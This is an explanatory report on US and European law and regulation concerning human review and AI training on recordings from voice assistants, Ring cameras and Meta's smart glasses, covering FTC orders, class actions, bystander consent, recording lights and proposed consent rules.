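For twenty years, Ring may not let employees or contractors review a customer's recording unless the law requires the review, Ring is investigating suspected illegal activity, Ring needs the recording for a legal claim, the review helps to prevent harm or financial loss, or the user has given "affirmative express consent". Reviewers must be trained and must attest that they will view the recording only for the purpose Ring has specified.

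The order defines affirmative express consent as "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous" agreement, which is almost the GDPR's wording. Ring must first tell the user everything relevant in a hard-to-miss disclosure separate from its privacy policy and terms. In an app, the disclosure must be unavoidable. Accepting general terms, closing a message, or agreeing through an interface designed to undermine the user's choice doesn't count as consent.

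A sentence about "manual (human)" review in a company's AI terms would clearly fail this test. A separate switch labelled "Help improve our cameras" would probably fail too, unless the company explained on the same screen that people may watch the recordings.

The order binds only Ring and covers only its home security cameras and related services. It restricts human review much more than AI training. The consent requirement applies when a person reviews a recording, and Ring had to delete the models it had built from recordings that people had reviewed and annotated. Neither provision would apply if Ring trained a model on private videos that nobody had watched, although Ring still could not mislead customers about the training.

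### The Alexa case

The government sued Amazon over Alexa on the same day it brought the Ring case, mainly over how Amazon kept and deleted recordings. Amazon had set Alexa to keep recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default, including those of children, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Children speak differently from adults, and the government alleged that their recordings gave Amazon valuable data for training Alexa to understand them.

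Amazon told parents they could delete their children's recordings, but until mid-2019 it deleted only the audio and kept using the transcripts to improve Alexa. The app made this hard to detect because both the play button and the text disappeared when a parent selected "delete recording". Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa users' recordings, and about half had no business need for it.

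Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. The court order required Amazon to delete children's information from profiles that had been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent asked it not to. Amazon may not use information deleted under the order to create or improve a model or other "data product".

However, the U.S. Department of Justice's proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) expressly allowed Amazon to keep using products it had created before the deletion. A parent could therefore get a recording deleted while Amazon kept a speech model trained on it. Ring paid less than a quarter as much as Amazon but had to give up models. The FTC objected that Ring had never had consent to review the videos, which is a stronger reason to delete a model than a failure to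 carry out a later deletion request.

The FTC has since tightened its children's privacy rule. Under amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026, parents must be able to agree to a service collecting their child's information without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. When it adopted the amendments, the FTC said that disclosing the information to train AI is not integral. A company would therefore need the parent's separate consent to give a child's recordings to another firm for AI training. The separate consent requirement doesn't apply when a company trains its own models.

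### Changing the terms after the sale

In February 2024 the FTC addressed companies that wanted to train AI on customer data they already held. The agency's blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (FTC, 2024) mainly warns that a company may break the law if it adopts "more permissive data practices", such as AI training, and tells customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms (quoted by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, 2024).

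The principle was already twenty years old. The FTC had accused Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading programme, of applying a revised privacy policy to information it had collected under the old one, and of not contacting the affected customers about the change.

Under this principle, a company that promised not to train AI on customers' recordings should ask them before using recordings made under that promise. The principle protects customers less when a new policy covers only future recordings. Meta emailed owners of its glasses when it began storing their voice recordings by default in April 2025. Owners could still fairly complain that they had bought glasses that let them opt out of storage, and now had to accept it or give up voice control.

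#### Whether the warning still guides enforcement

A blog post by FTC staff does not have the force of law, and the agency's leadership and priorities changed in January 2025. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the FTC later removed several years of business guidance, including posts about its privacy case against Amazon. The FTC seems to have kept the 2024 warning, which its website still listed in May 2026. Training slides from Privacy Security Academy (November 2025) marked the warning as "In" and the FTC's earlier guidance on biased products as "Out".

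The FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI itself. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to review old orders and try to change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews, as DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. But the agency has continued to bring deception cases.

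The case closest to home recordings involved Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, which falsely told advertisers that their "Active Listening" service could target adverts using conversations picked up by smart devices. They were reselling email lists. They also claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting apps' terms of service. In May 2026, the FTC announced settlements totalling $930,000 and wrote that clicking through mandatory terms was not opt-in consent to the use of voice data from people's homes. If the service had worked as advertised, using the data on that basis would itself have broken the law. PPC Land reported that the orders became final on 26 August.

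This is good evidence that the FTC still won't accept general terms as consent for this kind of data. It is weaker evidence about human review, because the FTC was discussing covert listening for advertising, which most people would find far more objectionable than a contractor correcting a weather request. The statement was also hypothetical, since nobody had listened to anything.

The FTC also brought a case in March 2026 about photographs used to train AI. The dating app OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, although OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. The FTC charged OkCupid with deception and reached a settlement that forbids it from misrepresenting how it uses personal data. Clarifai said it had deleted the photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million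 OkCupid user photos*.

So the FTC might still pursue the conduct described in the 2024 warning, but probably as deception. Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness more sparingly, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). A company deceives its customers if it promises that no one will listen to their recordings and then hires people to listen. The reluctance to use unfairness could make a big difference when a company discloses human review in an obscure clause, because it has arguably told the truth and the FTC might need to allege unfairness, as it did against Ring.

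### The lawsuits over Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa

Owners and other users sued Apple and Google soon after the newspaper reports of 2019, and Amazon faced similar suits. The Apple and Google cases concentrated on false activations because wiretapping law distinguishes intercepting a communication from being its intended recipient. Apple is the intended recipient of a command such as "Hey Siri, call my sister", so it can hardly be accused of intercepting it. But when Siri mistakes a remark for its wake phrase, Apple records a conversation between other people who haven't addressed it.

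Consent is a defence to wiretapping. Under federal law, one participant's consent is normally enough, but California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. California also allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, so even a weak claim involving millions of devices can expose a company to very large damages.

Google argued that users had accepted a privacy policy disclosing that the company collected audio. In 2020, at an early stage of the case, the judge was not persuaded that the policy established consent to recordings made when nobody had said the wake phrase. In 2021, the judge in the Siri case let most of the claims against Apple proceed. Neither case reached a verdict.

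The Alexa case relies more on consumer protection law. The plaintiffs claim that Amazon did not properly disclose that it kept recordings and used them for its own commercial benefit. In July 2025 a judge in Seattle allowed them to represent Alexa users across the country, but did not decide whether Amazon had done anything wrong.

| Assistant | Federal court | Stage and date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
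| Siri | Northern District of California | Settlement made public in January 2025 | $95 million |
| Google Assistant | Northern District of California | Settlement filed in January 2026 | $68 million |
| Alexa | Western District of Washington | Nationwide class approved in July 2025 | No settlement at that stage |

Siri users could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices, and had to swear that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. The $95 million settlement would have covered 4.75 million payments of $20, before lawyers' fees. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had deleted Siri audio collected before October 2019.

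Apple and Google both denied wrongdoing, and their settlements don't establish whether accepting a privacy policy counts as consent to human review. A judge reviewing a settlement examines whether it is fair to the people it covers, not whether the company broke the law. The settlement amounts mainly reflect the cost and risk of a trial.

### The case against Meta and EssilorLuxottica

Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta on 4 March 2026, five days after the Swedish newspapers published their investigation. Their proposed class action, number 3:26-cv-01897 in the Northern District of California, also names Luxottica of America, which belongs to Meta's eyewear partner EssilorLuxottica. It was the first privacy suit over the glasses in a US federal court, according to *Meta misleading consumers about AI glasses privacy, US suit claims* (Miller, 2026).

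The plaintiffs allege that Meta promoted the glasses as private and under the wearer's control while secretly sending footage to workers overseas (Gendron, 2026, *Meta AI glasses lawsuit alleges private footage secretly sent to overseas workers*). They also object that Meta did not disclose the glasses' connection to its data collection.

Others sued within weeks. *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses*, a list kept by the American consumer organisation Truth in Advertising, includes several cases from March 2026 and gives "designed for privacy" as the claim they dispute. *Tim Burman vs Meta Platforms* (2026) quotes more of Meta's advertising, including "You’re in control of your experience" and "Privacy Settings that matter". Some plaintiffs also sued the contractor, Sama. The plaintiffs in *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) accuse Sama, Meta and Luxottica of unlawful recording as well as deceptive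 marketing. *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026) likewise accuses the defendants of intercepting and using information without consumers' consent.

The Bartone plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 31 August, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers are now suing together and have added claims for bystanders who never consented. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg call it a consolidated suit in Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

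#### Advertising claims and privacy claims

The advertising claims and the privacy claims require different evidence. To show that Meta's advertising was misleading, a buyer must prove roughly that it would deceive a reasonable consumer and that it affected the purchase. The buyer can then ask for part of the price back, even if no contractor ever saw their recordings. Advertising claims suit a class action because all the buyers could have seen much the same slogans.

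A claim about interception or invasion of privacy depends more on what happened to a particular person's recordings. Most wearers can't know whether a reviewer saw their recordings, and Meta holds the records that would show it. The Stearns plaintiffs expect to get further evidence through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. If a court orders Meta to produce sampling rates or wearers' settings, the public might learn more from these cases than Meta has disclosed so far.

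#### Meta's defence

Meta has publicly relied on its disclosures, its filtering and the wearer's choice to share. In court, a defendant in its position would probably also argue that "designed for privacy" is puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. That is a decent argument about those three words. The phrase also has some factual basis, since the glasses have a recording light and keep gallery photos on the wearer's device by default.

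"You're in control" is harder to dismiss as puffery because it is a claim about what the wearer can do. In March 2026, American wearers could not refuse storage without giving up features. The setting Meta introduced in September for assistant captures helps its defence only from that date.

Courts have reached different results on how far small print can correct the impression an advert gives. In a 2008 case about fruit snacks for toddlers, the federal appeals court for the western states held that shoppers need not check the ingredients list to correct a misleading picture on the front of the packet. In 2023, in a case about shampoo labelled "Nature Fusion", the same court held that a shopper could be expected to read the back when the front was only ambiguous. Meta would want the judge to treat "designed for privacy" as ambiguous, like the shampoo label, while the plaintiffs would want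 it treated as misleading, like the fruit snack packet. Even if the judge found the phrase ambiguous, an ingredients list is much easier to find and understand than a sentence about manual review in separate AI terms.

#### Rulings so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on whether the claims over the glasses can proceed. In a suit over Facebook users' "voiceprints", a California judge said that Meta's privacy and use terms would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. The remark gives some idea of how judges might approach the defence. It is encouraging for Meta, though the terms' wording could still help the plaintiffs.

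Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a federal judge also refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's voiceprint claim. The parties disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her. If it had, the Illinois biometric law would require a written release, which is much more than an unread policy. The plaintiffs suing over the glasses can't simply make the same argument, because a voice recording is not automatically a voiceprint, and Meta alters the pitch of recordings before people review them.

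The FTC could bring a case of its own. Since 2020, an FTC order has barred Meta from misrepresenting how much control users have over the privacy of their information, and Meta can face large penalties if it violates the order. The agency does not appear to have taken public action over Meta's glasses.

### The senators' letter

Senators Wyden and Markey, both Democrats, wrote to Meta in October 2026, after an investigation by the technology site 404 Media, and asked whether bystanders can have their data deleted. Private lawsuits may take years to answer that question. American law gives most people outside states such as California no general right to demand deletion.

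Two senators writing on their own can't compel Meta to reply, though congressional committees can issue subpoenas. If Meta has replied, its response does not appear to be public. A detailed answer would still be useful because the FTC and private plaintiffs could hold Meta to any public promise it contained, but that also gives Meta's lawyers a reason to keep the answer vague.

### When a privacy policy counts as consent

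American courts sometimes treat a policy that hardly anyone reads as consent. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a claim over Facebook's tracking of people's visits to health websites. The users had accepted terms disclosing that Facebook collected information about their visits to other sites. The court held that this covered health sites too, though users might not have expected the tracking to include something so private.

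General wording has been less effective at establishing consent. Facebook argued that users had consented to it scanning their private messages for advertising, because its policy mentioned using information for "data analysis". A California judge rejected that argument in 2014, when Facebook asked for the case to be dismissed. "Product improvement", the phrase in Ring's terms, has the same weakness if a company relies on it to justify human review.

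A specific disclosure can also fail to establish consent if the company has said something different elsewhere. Google's general privacy policy described data collection by its Chrome browser, but a separate Chrome notice suggested that users who didn't synchronise their accounts would not send Google personal information. In 2024 the appeals court held that the trial judge should have asked what a reasonable user would understand from the two documents together, not whether the general policy technically covered the practice. A jury took a similar view in September 2025, when it awarded about $425 million to people whose app activity Google had collected after they used a privacy setting to turn tracking off.

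The FTC is stricter about consent than the courts. It rejected Ring's tick-box and Cox's mandatory terms as consent. Where an order requires affirmative express consent, a company cannot obtain it through a privacy policy, even a clear one.

Meta's position therefore depends on the recording. For a picture a wearer deliberately asked about, Meta can cite terms that mention human review, as Facebook did successfully in 2018. But the wearer can cite Meta's answer about who sees their photos, "You, and only you", and a setup screen that excluded photos from the data Meta asked to share. Those statements make the dispute look more like the Chrome case. Meta's argument is weakest for a picture the glasses took after a false activation, because the wearer did not choose to share it.

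## People who are recorded without being asked

The arguments over Meta's terms and slogans concern people who bought the glasses. A bystander may well have a Facebook account, but nobody showed them the glasses' terms or asked them to choose a setting.

One person can ordinarily give permission on another's behalf if the other person has authorised them, as when a patient asks a relative to speak to the hospital, or if the law has given them that role, as it does with parents. Buying a pair of recording glasses doesn't give the wearer either kind of authority over the people they record. If consent is a waiver, as Manson and O'Neill argue, a wearer who opts in waives duties that the company has to the wearer, but any duties it has to other people in the recording remain.

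### Partners, guests, children and strangers

A partner can give real permission more easily than most bystanders, because they know the glasses are in the house and can go through the app with the wearer. But a partner can live with the device without agreeing to what the company does with the pictures. The woman whom a worker in Nairobi saw undressing was apparently the wearer's wife, and being married to him did not make her a willing subject. Some partners also can't object freely. According to the EDPB, *The connected gaze*, a sociologist's report for the European data protection authorities, found that people sometimes use smart glasses to surveil each other, and that differences in skill give some people power over those they record.

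Guests are easier to ask, because a host can mention the pendant at the door and take it off. But everyone has to agree. If each of five guests had a one-in-five chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of all five agreeing would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A guest who objects has to say so in front of the others, so silence is poor evidence of consent. Hosts also can't warn guests about human review if they don't know about it themselves.

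Children can't themselves consent to having recordings of them reviewed or used to train AI. A parent can normally consent for their own child, but a father who wears camera glasses to a birthday party can't consent for the other children there. Even his authority over his own daughter exists to serve her interests, and it isn't clear that using recordings of her to improve a company's object detector does so.

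Strangers have the least chance to refuse. Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb told Soares that they would first have to know about the recording, then approach the wearer and ask them to delete it. That might work for a photo in the wearer's camera roll, but an assistant capture never appears there, so even a cooperative wearer may not know what to delete.

### Agreeing to be filmed

In a passage quoted by Hong, the amended US complaint against Meta argues that even a bystander who sees the glasses and agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta has neither told bystanders about storage and inspection overseas nor asked for their consent.

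As with a wearer's opt-in, a bystander's permission covers only what they understand and whatever obviously goes with it. Someone who nods at a friend's glasses understands that the friend is taking a picture. The nod doesn't also permit Meta, a company the bystander wasn't dealing with, to store the picture on its servers, show it to a contractor in another country or train a model on it. Many of the device's own buyers didn't expect these further uses, so they aren't obvious. People who never noticed the glasses have permitted even less.

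This argument is better than the more common complaint about secret filming, because Meta can't answer it by fitting a brighter recording light. Wearers also can't tell the people they film what Meta does with the pictures unless they know themselves.

The claim has legal weaknesses because American law often doesn't require consent for these uses, and a bystander will struggle to show that Meta used a picture of them in particular. Theresia Crone, a German activist, told Soares that it is "really difficult to prove that your data was used for AI training". Meta disputes the allegations. In its statement to Hong, Meta explained what may happen "if you use Meta AI", which covers the wearer but not the bystander in the complaint, who did not use it.

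### Arguments for recording people anyway

People who go out in public already accept that they will appear in other people's photographs. In many countries, a tourist may photograph a crowded square without asking everyone in it, and requiring them to ask would be impractical. This is a good reason to allow recording a distant figure in a street scene without asking.

*Die Zukunft des Sehens?* (Schmidt, 2026) reports a Bitkom survey in which 76% of German respondents did not want others to record them with smart glasses. Bitkom represents the industry, so it had no motive to inflate that number. The survey also found that 43% were interested in wearing smart glasses. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 19% (43 + 76 − 100) were interested in wearing smart glasses but did not want others to record them with such glasses.

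In an Austrian survey, 69% of respondents felt uneasy when people around them wore smart glasses, and 41% felt very uneasy (APA-OTS, *Umfrage zeigt*, 2026). The campaign group #aufstehn, which wants a complete ban, commissioned the survey. A comparable figure for phones would make both results easier to interpret, since many people also dislike appearing in a stranger's phone video.

A more basic problem is that the custom of tolerating photographs developed when pictures went into albums or on to friends' phones, not to contractors for labelling. The custom also doesn't extend to bedrooms and clinics.

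Meta's second reply is that it filters out identifying details, but the workers in Nairobi said that faces got through. If the filter always worked, most strangers would have little to complain about, because appearing as a blurred figure among millions of pictures would do them almost no harm. But a colleague who recognised someone's kitchen could still identify them, even with their face blurred.

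The third reply is that the assistant exists to help the wearer. Meta's short paper on its glasses, *Bystander Privacy* (2025), gives the examples of a driver asking about a parking sign and a person with a visual impairment looking for their keys. Few people would refuse to appear briefly in either picture. Helping the wearer justifies taking and analysing the picture, but it can't justify keeping it for training, because since September 2026 wearers have been able to turn off storage and still get their answers.

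### When the recording light comes on

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front called the capture LED. Meta's marketing page *What are smart glasses and how do AI glasses differ?* says this tiny LED lights up during recording "to indicate to others that the camera is on". A reader would naturally conclude that the camera is off when the light is off.

Meta's paper, dated July 2025, contradicts that. It divides the camera's work into "active capture", meaning photos and videos that the wearer wants to save, and "AI features", which help the assistant answer questions. The light signals active capture, including streaming. Meta leaves it off for AI features and promises other protections, "like removing key identifiable information". According to a footnote, the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, launched in 2023, are an exception because Meta built them so that the light comes on whenever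 the camera is used.

Meta's July 2026 answers to common questions are consistent with this. They state that the light blinks whenever the glasses capture content "for your gallery", but they are easy to misread because they do not mention assistant captures. However, Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks* implies that the light is on during Live AI sessions, since it suggests pausing a session if somebody sees the notification light and asks the wearer to stop. The writer may have had the 2023 model in mind, or Meta may treat continuous sessions differently.

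| Use of the camera | Recording light | What Meta may do with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery photo | Blinks briefly | Nothing, unless the wearer shares it or stores it in Meta's cloud |
| Gallery video | Blinks throughout | Nothing, with the same exceptions |
| Assistant capture, 2023 Ray-Ban Meta | On | Store, review and train on it, unless the wearer has turned storage off |
| Assistant capture, later models | Off, according to Meta's paper | The same |
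| Live AI session, later models | Sources conflict | The same |

On later models, the light warns people about pictures that normally stay with the wearer, but it stays off for pictures that go to Meta, even though contractors may look at them.

Meta has two reasons for this, and the better one is that people stop noticing a signal they see all the time. If the light blinked through every conversation with the assistant, it might no longer alert people that someone is filming them for the internet. That risk is real, but the light would need to blink only once, briefly, for a single question, and Meta could use a different colour or pattern for the assistant.

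The other reason is that bystanders mainly care about pictures the wearer might pass on, and that someone who asks for a menu translation intends "not to save or share an image". But Meta counts asking its assistant about a photo as sharing it. It is inconsistent to apply that definition when Meta needs the wearer's permission but not when it decides whether to warn the person in the picture.

Bystanders also depend more on filtering under this policy. On the 2023 model, they have both the light and the filter. On later models the filter replaces the light, so anyone whose face it misses gets no warning and no protection. Meta's paper gives no error rate for the filter.

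Future products could make the light even less useful. Meta has built prototype glasses that record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, and its executives don't want the light on while the glasses are recording, according to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026). At one photo every five seconds, an eight-hour day would produce 5,760 photos. Nobody could reasonably ask for permission that often, and a light that blinked all day would have the problem Meta describes.

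### Whether people notice the light

HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, published a survey in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on smart glasses as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Soares reports these results as HateAid's own study, without giving the sample size, method or question wording. Those details matter because HateAid is campaigning against the sale of the glasses. For instance, people shown a still photograph of a lit LED would probably do worse than people who saw it blink.

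In an American survey by Security.org, only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise the glasses, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026). This is broadly similar to HateAid's result and compatible with it, since "very confident" is a higher bar than HateAid's "confidently". Even journalists can get the signal wrong, as Schmidt's article does when it describes the light on Meta's glasses as red.

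The Dutch data protection authority (AP) tested the recording lights on six models of AI camera glasses in September and October 2026. Only one had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions, according to anoni.net's *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). Some of the other lights were too dim or didn't blink. Five of the six models kept recording when testers covered the light. The AP did not name the models because it had tested only a sample, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026).

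Bitkom says that on many models the camera switches off if someone tapes over the light. Meta says its glasses have done this since the second generation, and in July 2026 it announced that they would also detect a light that someone had destroyed. Both claims could be compatible with the Dutch result. Meta's glasses are by far the most popular, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026), so if Meta's detection works, most glasses on the street could have it even though most models in the shops don't. Anyone who wants to test a pair can buy stickers made to cover the light, which a Chinese newspaper found online for 2 to 10 yuan, according to Anoni.net.

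The AP also found other problems that affect bystanders. Several of the glasses had a flaw that let a person nearby take control without a password and retrieve pictures not yet imported to the phone. One pair recorded without its user noticing, so the wearer hadn't decided to record anyone.

### Complaints and lawsuits in Germany and the Netherlands

German law bans the sale of devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for filming people unnoticed. In August 2026 HateAid filed a criminal complaint under that law with prosecutors in Frankfurt. The complaint targets the managers of Meta's Irish device company, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and four retailers, according to HateAid's *Big Brother is watching*. HateAid wants one model banned, the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, and proposes that future glasses be recognisable, for example through coloured markings around the cameras.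 One of the retailers, MediaMarkt, replied that its suppliers are contractually required to deliver lawful goods, according to Reuters' *Germany* (2026).

The light is central to this dispute because a camera that signals when it is recording is hard to call hidden. Germany's network regulator sees no basis for banning the glasses because the LED makes recording recognisable. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner examined the glasses and disagreed. Hamburg took apart the first-generation model, whose light comes on whenever the camera is used. The network regulator's reasoning is even harder to apply to later models, which take pictures for the assistant with the light off.

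Prosecutors had begun a preliminary review when Slashdot published *German Advocacy Group Lodges Criminal Complaint Over Meta AI Glasses*, and no charges appear to have followed by early December. Markeviciute (2026), in *Meta smart glasses ban ignores Europe's wider surveillance threat*, questions whether a ban on the glasses would be proportionate and whether other EU countries could apply the same idea.

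Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, wants the law to cover any device technically capable of recording unnoticed, except assistive technology. Read literally, that would include a phone in a shirt pocket, so lawmakers would have to narrow the wording. The proposal is only a request so far.

On 24 November the German consumer federation, vzbv, announced a separate lawsuit against Ray-Ban's owner, Luxottica, at a higher court in Berlin. It sued because Ray-Ban's online shop doesn't warn buyers before they pay that they may be legally responsible for data the glasses collect about other people. The federation has also started proceedings against Meta over its advertising and the small white light. Anoni.net treats a formal suit against Meta as still to come, although the federation announced in its headline that it was suing both companies.

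If vzbv wins against Ray-Ban, buyers will learn about their duties. That could make some wearers more careful, but it would not change what Meta does with the pictures.

The Dutch actions go further. On 19 November the Dutch data protection authority (AP) advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, though shops may still sell them. A week later the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, Offlimits and other Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, require changes to pairs already sold and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is expected by 24 December.

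Only the demand about training addresses the US complaint's argument, since it would apply whether or not anybody noticed the glasses. It would be awkward to carry out literally, because Meta can't tell from a face whether someone is in the Netherlands and would have to rely on the wearer's location. The simplest way to comply would be to exclude every assistant capture made in the country from training.

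### What could protect bystanders

#### Blurring before upload

If the glasses or the connected phone blurred faces before sending a picture, Meta's reviewers and training software would not receive the unblurred faces, and bystanders would not have to do anything. Blurring would use more battery power and prevent some useful answers, such as telling a blind wearer whether a friend is smiling.

A company could avoid this problem by sending the unblurred original to produce the answer, deleting it immediately and keeping only a blurred copy. Bystanders would then have to rely on the company's promise to delete the original, as Echo owners now rely on such a promise for their recordings. Any face detector will also miss some faces, and blurring does not protect a guest whose voice a pendant has recorded.

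#### Signals that broadcast a refusal

A phone could broadcast a "do not record me" message over Bluetooth, which nearby glasses would have to obey. But Bluetooth reaches across a whole café, so the glasses could detect that somebody there objects without being able to identify who. They could blur everyone in range, even if only one person objected, or compare faces with a picture the objector had supplied. The second option would require people to share a picture of their face to keep it from being recorded. Either way, the system would treat small children and people without a phone as willing to be recorded.

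The apps available now warn bystanders that smart glasses may be nearby. Nearby Glasses, for example, scans for Bluetooth identifiers belonging to Meta, Luxottica, Snap and other manufacturers. It misses brands that aren't on its list, can mistake a virtual reality headset for glasses, and can't detect whether a pair is recording. The warning helps somewhat in places a bystander can leave, such as a bar, but not on a moving train.

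*People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) mentions jokes about singing Disney songs, presumably so that copyright filters will block the video. This could only stop publication, and a recording made with the assistant goes to Meta's servers even if nobody posts it.

#### Restricted places

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has advised hospitals, courts and religious buildings to ban camera glasses in their house rules, according to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). Hamburg's parliament passed a motion in September calling for the glasses to be banned on public transport and in swimming pools. The hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned smart glasses without exceptions and told people whose smart glasses have prescription lenses to bring a different pair.

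These rules protect people where recordings are likely to be most sensitive, and they don't depend on the company's filters or promises. But someone has to recognise the glasses to enforce them, and HateAid's survey suggests many people can't. A rule without exceptions also shuts out a blind visitor who uses the glasses to find the right ward. A hospital could let that visitor keep them on with storage turned off, but staff couldn't easily check that it was off. The rules also don't help people recorded in a private home by its owner, because no one there enforces rules against the owner.

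#### Keeping people out of training

A company could discard every picture that shows a person before it selects material for training. This is technically easier than blurring because software doesn't have to find the exact edges of a face or work out whose it is. Mistakes also do less harm. A blurring filter that mistakes a hand for a face leaves a damaged picture in the training set, whereas wrongly discarding a picture removes only one out of millions, so the company can discard any that are doubtful.

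If companies discarded recordings of everyone except the wearer, their models would learn less about scenes with people in them, and an assistant that can't recognise an approaching cyclist is of little use to a blind pedestrian. Paid volunteers could supply those scenes. The loss would be greater for speech, because companies would lose the other side of every conversation.

Excluding pictures from training also does not stop human reviewers from seeing them, unless the company applies the filter before it chooses pictures for review. The company could use the same software for both exclusions. The shopper would still get an answer about the jars, but the picture with the other customer's arm in it would not be used for training or shown to reviewers.

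## What disclosure and consent rules should require

Companies would lose useful data if they discarded recordings of bystanders or asked users for consent more clearly, because some users would say no. Few companies are likely to do either unless someone makes them. Regulators and campaigners published a lot of advice on smart glasses and other connected devices in 2026, but not much of it deals directly with human review.

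### What regulators and advocates already recommend

CNIL's June 2026 compendium collects positions that data protection authorities had already taken. According to the compendium, companies did not originally collect recordings from smart glasses to improve AI, so they need a legal ground for this new purpose and must tell users about it. Its introduction mentions reports of workers viewing intimate footage, but none of the collected recommendations covers who may view a recording.

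Canada's privacy commissioner advises people to favour devices with physical mute buttons and sliding camera covers, which work whatever the company's policy is. Japan's authority requires operators of advertising displays that analyse faces to state their purpose precisely enough for people to predict that their facial features will be used to choose adverts. "To improve our products" would fail a similar test for smart glasses, because nobody could predict from it that a contractor would view footage of their kitchen.

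The Berlin Group is an international working group on data protection led by Germany's federal commissioner. In June 2026 it published a paper on extended reality, technologies that add digital content to a person's surroundings or replace them with a virtual scene. The paper makes recommendations to policymakers and developers, according to *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘Wearables’* (2026), a German news listing. In its own statement, the EDPB cites the paper and warns about recording, live streaming and sharing footage from smart glasses.

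The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, finished its guidance on connected consumer products on 11 June. The guidance covers how to ask for informed consent, how to explain the use of data and what tools people need to exercise their rights, according to the ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026). CNIL's compendium adds that it also covers products with different interfaces or several users, both common problems with speakers and glasses. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) uses the example of a thermostat to illustrate the gap the regulator wants to close. The owner agrees to a very long privacy notice, and within days the device is sending data about the household's routines to several other companies.

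EFF's advice is mainly for wearers. It says that besides changing their settings, they should decide what they want the glasses for, stick to that, and check with friends before recording. EFF also wants Meta to offer automatic face blurring for footage that wearers upload. Careful owners can follow EFF's advice, but it leaves most of the work to them.

| Text | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
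| GDPR and the European rule on device access | Companies, and some wearers | Binding |
| Ring order, 2023 | Ring | Binding on Ring only |
| British guidance, June 2026 | Manufacturers and developers | Not binding, but explains laws that are |
| EDPB statement, October 2026 | Users, manufacturers and service providers | Not binding, but shows how regulators read the GDPR |
| G7 compendium, June 2026 | General readers and regulators | None |
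| Berlin Group paper, June 2026 | Policymakers and developers | None |
| EFF's advice | Buyers and wearers | None |

A company can be fined for breaking the law that the guidance explains, but not for ignoring the guidance itself. Andrew Laughlin of the British consumer organisation Which? welcomed the new guidance but said in the ICO's announcement that "guidance on its own isn't enough". The ICO plans to check this year whether makers of connected televisions get genuine consent, but it did not announce a similar check on smart glasses.

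### Rules for asking the user

#### Separate switches

Separate switches for storage, human review and AI training would overlap. A user could refuse storage but allow review, which is contradictory because a company can't review a recording it has already deleted. It would be simpler to ask about storage only where it benefits the user, such as to remind them where they parked. Permission for review or training could then include a short storage period for that use alone.

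The user's answers also have to reach everyone who handles the recording. CNIL's compendium mentions "sticky policies", privacy rules attached to the data. A contractor's software could check the rule and block reviewers from seeing any picture the user had released for training but not for human review. The main drawback is that software would have to label those pictures, with no person to correct its mistakes.

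#### A plain statement about people

The screen with the button should also include the sentence "Employees and contractors may look at your pictures, including ones the glasses take by mistake." These fifteen words would be easy to add and would probably change some answers, since speaker owners in the 2019 survey rejected quality control by a person about twice as often as quality control by software. The company would lose recordings from people who object once they know about human review, but those people had never knowingly agreed to it.

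#### Off by default

Turning human review and AI training off by default stops a company from treating inattention as permission, but it counts indifferent people as refusing. A setup screen could avoid both errors by requiring an answer, with equally sized "Yes" and "No" buttons and neither preselected. Existing owners who ignore a notification haven't answered, so the setting should stay off for them.

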